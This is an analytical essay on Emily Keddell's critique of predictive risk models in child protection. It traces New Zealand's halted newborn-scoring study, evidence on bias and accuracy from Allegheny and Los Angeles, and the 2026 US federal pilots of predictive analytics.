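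"Accuracy" is a poor word for the figures of 48% and 37%, which are positive predictive values and count only the flagged children. A cut-off at the top two deciles would classify about 83% of all children correctly. But a useless model that never flagged anybody would classify 87% correctly, because most children have no finding.

The team's favourite comparison, that the model performed about as well as mammography does in women without symptoms, is also flawed. A biopsy can show whether a woman with a suspicious mammogram has cancer, but a social worker has no such test for abuse that has not happened yet. Keddell's underlying question remains whether the model is accurate enough for what the state will do with it. Being wrong about 63% of flagged families may be tolerable if they are offered free childcare, but not if they are investigated.

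One of the post's footnotes also mistakenly puts the top decile at 1,425 people, or 2.5% of the 57,986 children. In the team's report, 1,425 is the number of children who would enter the top decile in a single year, out of roughly 20,000 starting a first spell. The top decile contained 6.9% of the children in the study, or about 4,000. The error makes the flagged group look smaller than it was, but doesn't affect the 48% figure.

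The minister had already stopped the next stage, though apparently neither Keddell nor the public knew. Anne Tolley became Minister for Social Development in October 2014 and in November received a plan for an "observational study". Under the plan, the ministry would score every child born in 2015, wait two years and check whether the high-scoring children had more recorded maltreatment. Tolley wrote on the document, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and halted the study. Her decision became public in July 2015.

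Tolley thought the ministry meant to stand back while children came to harm. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* says that it did not, and that police and social workers would have responded to reports as usual. Dare said the same in public. There was a good reason not to act on the scores during a test. Social workers who knew which children had high scores might look harder at those families, find more to substantiate, and make the model seem better than it was. Still, Tolley's discomfort is understandable, because if the scores worked, officials would have held warnings about particular babies for two years without using them.

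Bukowitz and O'Loughlin interviewed Tolley in 2021 about the decision for *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022). Tolley objected to the study, but also said that bureaucrats or academics had developed the model with little idea of life "on the ground", doubted that the public would accept it, and preferred solutions that came from communities. Their account does not mention Keddell. The June post can't have influenced a decision taken seven months earlier. The journal article had been online for almost four months when the decision was taken, but there is no evidence that Tolley read it or that it affected the advice. Keddell and Tolley opposed parts of the same plan, for reasons that only partly overlapped.

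Some of the work continued after the halt. Ballantyne found that the second part of the next stage, which tested how scores affected social workers' decisions on written cases, went ahead, although Bukowitz and O'Loughlin write that Tolley stopped both parts. The ministry's page supports Ballantyne's account, as it describes continuing work, which officials expected to finish in early 2016, on old, anonymised cases.

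### Predicting a decision

The blog post's most important argument was that the model predicted substantiated findings, which are social workers' decisions. In 2014, the same year as the ethics article, Keddell had reviewed the international research on how such decisions vary. Keddell made this the subject of *Substantiation decision-making and risk prediction in child protection systems* (2016), published in *Policy Quarterly*, a New Zealand public policy journal.

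The records can be misleading in two ways. First, some abuse is never reported to the agency, and families on benefits or at schools with social workers are more visible to the people who make reports. Second, once a report arrives, the result depends partly on who handles it. The Reimagining Social Work post cited a 2013 Child Poverty Action Group monograph by Wynd, which found that the share of reports that were substantiated ranged from 5% to 48% between offices.

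That wide range doesn't show by itself that offices treat the same case differently. If the police in one town report every domestic callout and those in another report only the worst, the first town's office will substantiate a smaller share of its reports even if both offices apply the same standard. Keddell and Hyslop's later survey provided better evidence, because practitioners disagreed about the same written case.

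The two problems would also affect the model differently. The team suggested adding neighbourhood data in future, so the original model probably could not distinguish between offices, and random differences between them would mostly add random error to its predictions. Unequal reporting is worse because the model can learn it. Suppose nurses and teachers are quicker to report families on long-term benefits. Time on a benefit would then predict substantiation even if those parents were no more dangerous than others, and the model would raise their scores. Testing the model on the other 30% of the records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those records contain the same bias.

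Supporters had claimed that the model was free of race and class bias. The team left out ethnicity because it worried about stereotyping, and Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that including it made very little difference to performance. They also argued that a common threshold would reduce the effect of workers' preconceptions. Keddell expected the model to reproduce any bias already in the reports. Leaving out ethnicity does not rule this out, because variables such as a parent's own child protection record can carry much of the same information. Keddell developed the argument in a 2019 article on algorithmic justice.

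The team had always been open about the limits of the outcome. They used the phrase "maltreatment finding" to remind readers that it was an administrative definition, and said that the model could not detect hidden abuse. The ministry's own researchers went further in the feasibility study, which covered all newborns and drew on five sets of records. According to Ballantyne, they broadly supported the model but recognised considerable problems in using contact with the system as a stand-in for abuse. They wanted the work to continue, but their view of these problems was close to Keddell's.

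A model can also score only the people in its data. After the killing of a child named Moko, a reader of Reimagining Social Work asked whether the government should look at the tool again. Someone argued in an unsigned reply that the tool would probably not have flagged Moko. He was staying with other carers under an informal arrangement, and the authorities apparently did not know that one of the adults lived at the address.

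Researchers can test the objection about substantiation by using an outcome that depends less on a social worker's judgment. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein built a model on children born in 2010, scored those born in 2011, and examined whether the children with the highest scores were also at greater risk of injury and death. A link would suggest that high scores reflect real danger as well as official attention. It would not show how much of a particular family's score came from each, and poverty also raises the risk of accidents and illness.

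## How has Keddell's work on algorithms developed since 2016?

Even after Tolley's decision, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development tried another model at the national intake centre, where social workers decide what to do with new reports. Abroad, English councils and American counties had begun using models on real cases. Keddell turned from the ethics of a proposal to what such tools learn from their data and how well they perform.

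### Two articles for practitioners

The London borough of Hackney used an algorithm to choose families for early help. Steve Liddicott had defended the idea, arguing that when there was less money for prevention, finding the neediest families sooner could keep children out of child protection. Keddell and Tony Stanley, a former chief social worker for children's services in Birmingham, replied in the magazine *Community Care* in March 2018. They argued that an algorithm turns a shortage of services into a problem of "accurate fit, rather than inadequate size", and that the software takes money that could have paid for help.

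They also asked whether a family that turned down a voluntary service would get a higher score and answered "probably", but offered no evidence that Hackney's model worked this way. Their point about data was stronger. A council that uses its housing records has a lot of data on its tenants and very little on homeowners, so a homeowner's child is less likely to get a high score, whatever is happening at home.

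The next month, in *Risk prediction tools in child welfare contexts*, a post for husITa, Keddell cited a result from the ministry's model for newborns. The local child protection office was the fourth most predictive of 15 variables, even after the researchers controlled for poverty. Part of a baby's score therefore depended on which office covered the family's address. This fits what Keddell and Hyslop had heard from staff, but it doesn't prove that some offices were stricter, because the areas they serve may differ in other ways.

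Keddell also compared models with people in the post. In the trial at the intake centre, social workers' predictions were right 60% of the time and the model's 66%, which Keddell called a small but interesting improvement. Keddell then noted that only 25% of the newborns in the earlier model's top risk decile later had a substantiated finding, and concluded that the social workers were "far more accurate" than that model. This doesn't follow, because the 60% appears to be the share of all predictions that were right, while the 25% is a positive predictive value for newborns, very few of whom will ever have a finding. Only the 60% and 66% figures compare people and a model on the same task, and they slightly favour the model.

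By December 2018 a government review had confirmed that neither New Zealand model was in use. Commenting on the review in *How fair is an algorithm?*, Keddell asked for more studies comparing models with people in the same setting. One American study had found that people recruited online predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a tool used in criminal justice. Keddell added that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, because a social worker talking to a family also builds the relationship that makes help possible.

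### The argument of "Algorithmic justice"

Keddell's *Algorithmic Justice in Child Protection* (2019) is the fullest version of the critique. It first argues that a model of child abuse should learn from all abused children or a random sample of them, but that child protection records cover only the children somebody reported. Among New Zealand children born in 1998, 10% had a substantiated finding. A long-running study of people born in the early 1970s found that 10% had definitely suffered abuse and a further 27% probably had. The difference in birth years makes the comparison rough, but the records clearly miss a lot of abuse.

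Keddell cites an American study of young people in detention as evidence that the gaps are also unequal. Similar shares of white and African American youths said they had suffered abuse (86% and 83%), but 12% of the white youths and 19% of the African American youths had a court record of it. A model trained on the court records would rate the African American youths as having been at much greater risk. Young people in detention are an unusual group, so the size of the gap may be different in other groups.

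The next problem is the outcome the model learns to predict. If one office treats exposure to domestic violence as abuse and another usually doesn't, the model will give higher scores to children near the first office. A parent's own childhood contact with child protection was the third most predictive variable in the newborn model. A ministerial inquiry in the 1980s had blamed cultural racism for the high number of Māori children in the system then. A biased decision about a child in 1985 could therefore raise the score of that person's baby 30 years later.

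Keddell also noticed that health records had not improved the newborn model, although parents' mental illness and drug use are known to be linked to abuse. Keddell suspected that the model was tracking official surveillance more than abuse. That is possible, but the health records may have added little because the benefit and child protection records already contained much of the same information.

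Feedback loops can then make the errors worse. If a child gets a low score, the agency closes the report and the abuse continues but nobody reports it again, the prediction will look correct in the records. A child with a high score gets a visit, and a worker who visits is more likely to find something to record. If the agency later retrains the model on these records, the model will learn from both mistakes. The developers of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, acknowledged that they could not see what happened to many of the children whose reports the county had closed.

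Collecting more data can help predictive models but can also harm parents. Chicago dropped a tool made by Eckerd Connect that had rated 4,000 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years, yet had missed children who did come to serious harm. One proposed fix was to stop deleting the records of investigations that found no abuse. This would help a model to tell cases apart, but some states delete such records so that an unfounded accusation doesn't count against a parent next time. The records are also hard to interpret, since three unfounded reports may reflect a neighbour's spite or a problem that three workers each missed. Safe and Stable Futures, an American group that promotes predictive models, wants agencies to keep the records for internal use and argues that deleting them destroys information needed to protect children.

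In her argument about rights, Keddell returns to the 2015 objection about consent and adds that a social worker who doesn't understand a score can't explain it to the parents. She also argues for a right to be judged as an individual. A high score means that a family resembles other families who had a bad outcome, while the law normally judges people on what they have done. Taken alone, this objection is too broad, because a social worker who worries about a baby whose parents use heroin is also reasoning from other families. The objection is stronger when a score triggers an investigation than when it prompts somebody to read the file.

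Finally, Keddell argues that social workers can become a "moral crumple zone", a term borrowed from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A person working with an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Social workers may be accused of not thinking if they follow a wrong score, or of ignoring a warning if they override a correct one.

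Keddell conceded that workers might feel less pressure than this suggests, since a quarter of the Allegheny practitioners who used the tool overrode its recommendations. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) supports this point with verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. This suggests workers are unlikely to follow scores blindly, but it also limits how much good a tool can do. The transcripts can't show who would be blamed after a child's death.

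Keddell admits that people share many of these faults. Social workers can be arbitrary and biased, they rely on rules of thumb learned from an unrepresentative set of cases, and their profession has a history of carrying out oppressive policies. Keddell argues that an algorithm repeats these faults, makes them look scientific and is harder to explain. But a model is easier to check than a person in one respect, because a researcher with access to it can change one detail of a case and run it again in seconds. Keddell and Hyslop needed 67 practitioners and an invented family to look for ethnic bias, and their result was still uncertain. Getting access to a model is difficult, though, and Keddell was right to complain that Allegheny would not publish the weights of its variables.

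### What the evaluations found

Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein found that high-scoring children had higher rates of injury and death. Keddell accepted that hospital records are a more objective outcome than a social worker's finding and cover more of the population in a country with a national health system, but still worried that a model could pick up spurious correlations. The study is good evidence that the scores reflect real danger to some extent. This makes it hard to sustain the strongest version of Keddell's argument, that the scores may have little to do with harm.

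Evaluations of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool ask what happens when an agency uses a model. Since 2016 staff who answer the county's child protection hotline have seen a score of up to 20 for each report. They must discuss high scores with a supervisor, but people still decide whether to investigate. An independent evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince in 2019 compared decisions before and after the tool arrived:

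| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children whose worker then opened a case | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| The same, Black children only | 47% | 47% |
| The same, white children only | 39% | 46% |
| Children not investigated and not reported again within six months | 73.9% | 72.3% |

The changes were small, and the last one was in the wrong direction. The evaluation also found that the tool had not made workers more consistent with one another. Keddell objected that opening a case is a weak test of whether the tool is biased, because it is another human decision, made by someone who knows that a colleague has already chosen to investigate. This objection is fair, but it equally weakens Keddell's remark that 53% of the investigations were still false positives. Keddell also pointed out that the share of reported Black and white children whom the county went on to investigate was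 missing.

Later research has provided something close to it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* summarises studies of the tool's causal effects. Among the highest-risk reports, the racial gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated children, the gap between Black and white removal rates fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Staff also investigated fewer reports with a low predicted risk of removal and more with a high one.

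This is the best evidence against Keddell's expectation that such tools would reproduce existing inequalities, but there are reasons for caution. The county wrote the summary itself, and the size and precision of the reductions varied. A gap can narrow because an agency investigates fewer Black children or because it investigates more white children, and families would experience these very differently. The county had no structured risk assessment before 2016, which made it easier for the tool to improve on earlier practice. The tool also predicts removal, which is a decision by the system, so closer agreement with its scores doesn't establish that children are safer.

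A pilot in Los Angeles County was a more direct test of safety. Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who helped to develop the model, described it in *Emerging Insights*, a CELCIS webinar. Supervisors may oversee 20 to 40 open investigations. Each night the model checks new investigations and emails a supervisor about the roughly one in ten that look most serious. The county tried this in three of its 19 offices, and Putnam-Hornstein reported over 20% fewer deaths and near-deaths than in similar high-risk cases elsewhere.

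That would be a very important result if it holds up. But deaths are rare, and with only three offices, a few cases or one very good manager could make a large difference. The design also avoids some of Keddell's objections, because the model flags families the county is already investigating and brings no new ones into the system. Keddell argued in the abstract for a 2018 seminar, *Predictive risk tools in child welfare*, that fairness depends on the data, the particular use and the alternative. By that standard, the Los Angeles tool is easier to defend than the plan to score every newborn.

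In the webinar Vaithianathan also supported Keddell's older point that caseworkers can judge the same family differently. The Los Angeles model uses structured records and leaves out caseworkers' notes, partly because the notes contradict each other. One worker may record drug use in a home where another sees none. But workers like these also make many of the decisions in the structured records.

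### Why countries adopt or abandon the tools

In *Three Roads to Rome?* (2021), Jørgensen, Webb, Keddell and Neil Ballantyne compared the politics of predictive tools in New Zealand, England and Denmark. They used existing research, news reports and policy documents, and asked why similar technology had such different fates. The article appeared in a journal issue in 2022.

In New Zealand a single ministry ran child protection, so one minister could stop the project. In England 152 local authorities do this work, and an earlier study had counted 53 using predictive tools, broadly defined. Central government had cut its grants to councils by 60% on average since 2010. It also ran the Troubled Families Programme, which paid councils for finding families with problems such as truancy or unemployment and resolving those problems. Councils therefore had a financial reason to link their records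 and search them. Hackney gave up its tool because it did not "realise the expected benefits". A trial of machine learning in several councils found no evidence that the models predicted risk well, but other councils continued to use predictive tools.

Danish politicians promoted algorithms as part of a long campaign to digitise public services. The municipality of Gladsaxe planned to combine data on health, housing and ethnicity to find vulnerable children, but paused the plan because of legal doubts about linking the data. In a 2018 survey, more than half of local governments still thought such tools were likely to become common in child protection within five years.

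The article concludes that governments like these tools for finding problems among the poor but reject them when they reach people who don't expect state attention. The New Zealand case is the weakest support for this. Jørgensen and colleagues first say the model probably threatened the privacy of the governing party's middle-class voters, but in the conclusion they treat fear of those voters as the reason the plan failed. Tolley's own reasons included much more than whether the public would accept the plan. The English case is more convincing because the payments to councils are documented.

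Keddell returned to the ethics of the tools in a chapter of the 2023 Sage handbook. The chapter has the same main title as the husITa post, "The devil in the detail". By then Keddell was also doing fieldwork on a question the critique had left unanswered.

### Where the reports come from

Keddell had argued for years, mostly from other people's statistics, that reports of concern are a poor guide to abuse. With Colhoun, Norris, Willing and Cormack, Keddell began studying how people decide to make a report. The University of Otago lists research reports from the project on schools and on families' experiences (2023) and on the police (2024), followed by journal articles on community reporters (2024), school staff (2025) and the police (2026). One of the conference papers has the question "Where do big data come from?" in its title. Members of the team have asked the same question about interRAI,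 a standard assessment used with older people.

The title of the 2025 article quotes a view from the schools that "you'd do it straight away" if you thought a report would make a difference. A teacher who has made two reports and heard nothing may not make a third, and in the data used by a model, the child's record will then look the same as that of a child who is safe. The community organisations that described delay and silence to Keddell and colleagues had the same reason to stop reporting. The agency's past responses therefore affect its future data, and the feedback loop described in the 2019 article can begin before anyone has calculated a score.

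Police reports could distort the data in the opposite direction, because a family in a home with thin walls and worried neighbours may build up a long record while a family in a detached house has none. A change in police policy could raise or lower the number of reports in a month without parents treating their children any differently. A model trained on older reports would then be less accurate on the new ones until someone retrained it.

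The Independent Children's Monitor reported in *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026) that Māori are 27% of New Zealand's young people but the subject of 57% of reports of concern. A quarter of the young Māori reported in the past year had ten or more earlier reports. Keddell's work suggests that some of this is due to closer surveillance. The Monitor interprets it as unmet need, and thinks there would be fewer repeat reports if children got the right help the first time.

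If the tenth report mostly reflects surveillance, a model that counts reports will exaggerate the danger. If it reflects nine failures to help, a high score is deserved, and a tool that shows a busy worker the whole history could be useful. A Los Angeles supervisor told Putnam-Hornstein that finding the same information used to take 41 clicks. Counting reports can't distinguish between these explanations, so research on the people who make the reports is worthwhile.

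### Predictive tools in 2026

American federal policy has moved firmly in favour of the tools. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees child welfare funding, made the case for them in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026). Most American agencies still assess risk by filling in forms, which ACF describes as slow, open to human error and barely predictive. It says predictive models are more accurate and consistent and take much less work, and it cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that they could improve safety and reduce disparities.

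The comparison with paper forms is reasonable because most agencies would otherwise use them. The claim about consistency needs qualifying, because although a model gives the same score to the same data every time, the 2019 Allegheny evaluation found that workers who saw the scores were no more consistent with each other than before.

In May ACF (2026) offered $6 million for pilots, after an executive order directed it to expand states' use of predictive analytics. It argued that the tools could both flag urgent cases and steer low-risk families away from the system. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported that eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation would each get about $600,000 for three-year projects due to start on September 30. Alex Adams, who heads ACF, said the projects were for "decision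 support, not decision making". The projects must train staff, involve communities and evaluate their results. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) noted that critics still object to surveillance and bias.

Keddell's latest statement, a three-page encyclopedia entry titled *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare* (Keddell, 2026), came out on June 16, less than three weeks after ACF offered the money. It repeats the main objections of 2019, which are that the scores are not necessarily more accurate than people, that false positives are high, that the data do not reflect how much abuse occurs, and that it is unfair to judge a family by its similarity to others. Keddell now suggests two partial remedies, which are to have the people a tool will affect help design it ("design justice") and to use the tools only with a family's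 consent.

The American pilots partly provide the first remedy, if "involving communities" means more than informing them. Consent could work for voluntary services, as Keddell had proposed in 2015, but it could hardly work on a hotline, where staff must quickly decide whether to investigate parents who may not know that anyone has reported them. A strict consent requirement would therefore rule out the kind of tool with the most published evidence behind it.

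Interest has also revived in New Zealand. A March 2026 article in *The Conversation* discussed what the country might gain or risk by using predictive models more actively. Information for Practice brought it to social workers' attention in *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* (2026). The article started, as Liddicott had in Hackney, from a service under strain. A model might save child protection workers time searching files, but they would still need services to refer the identified families to.
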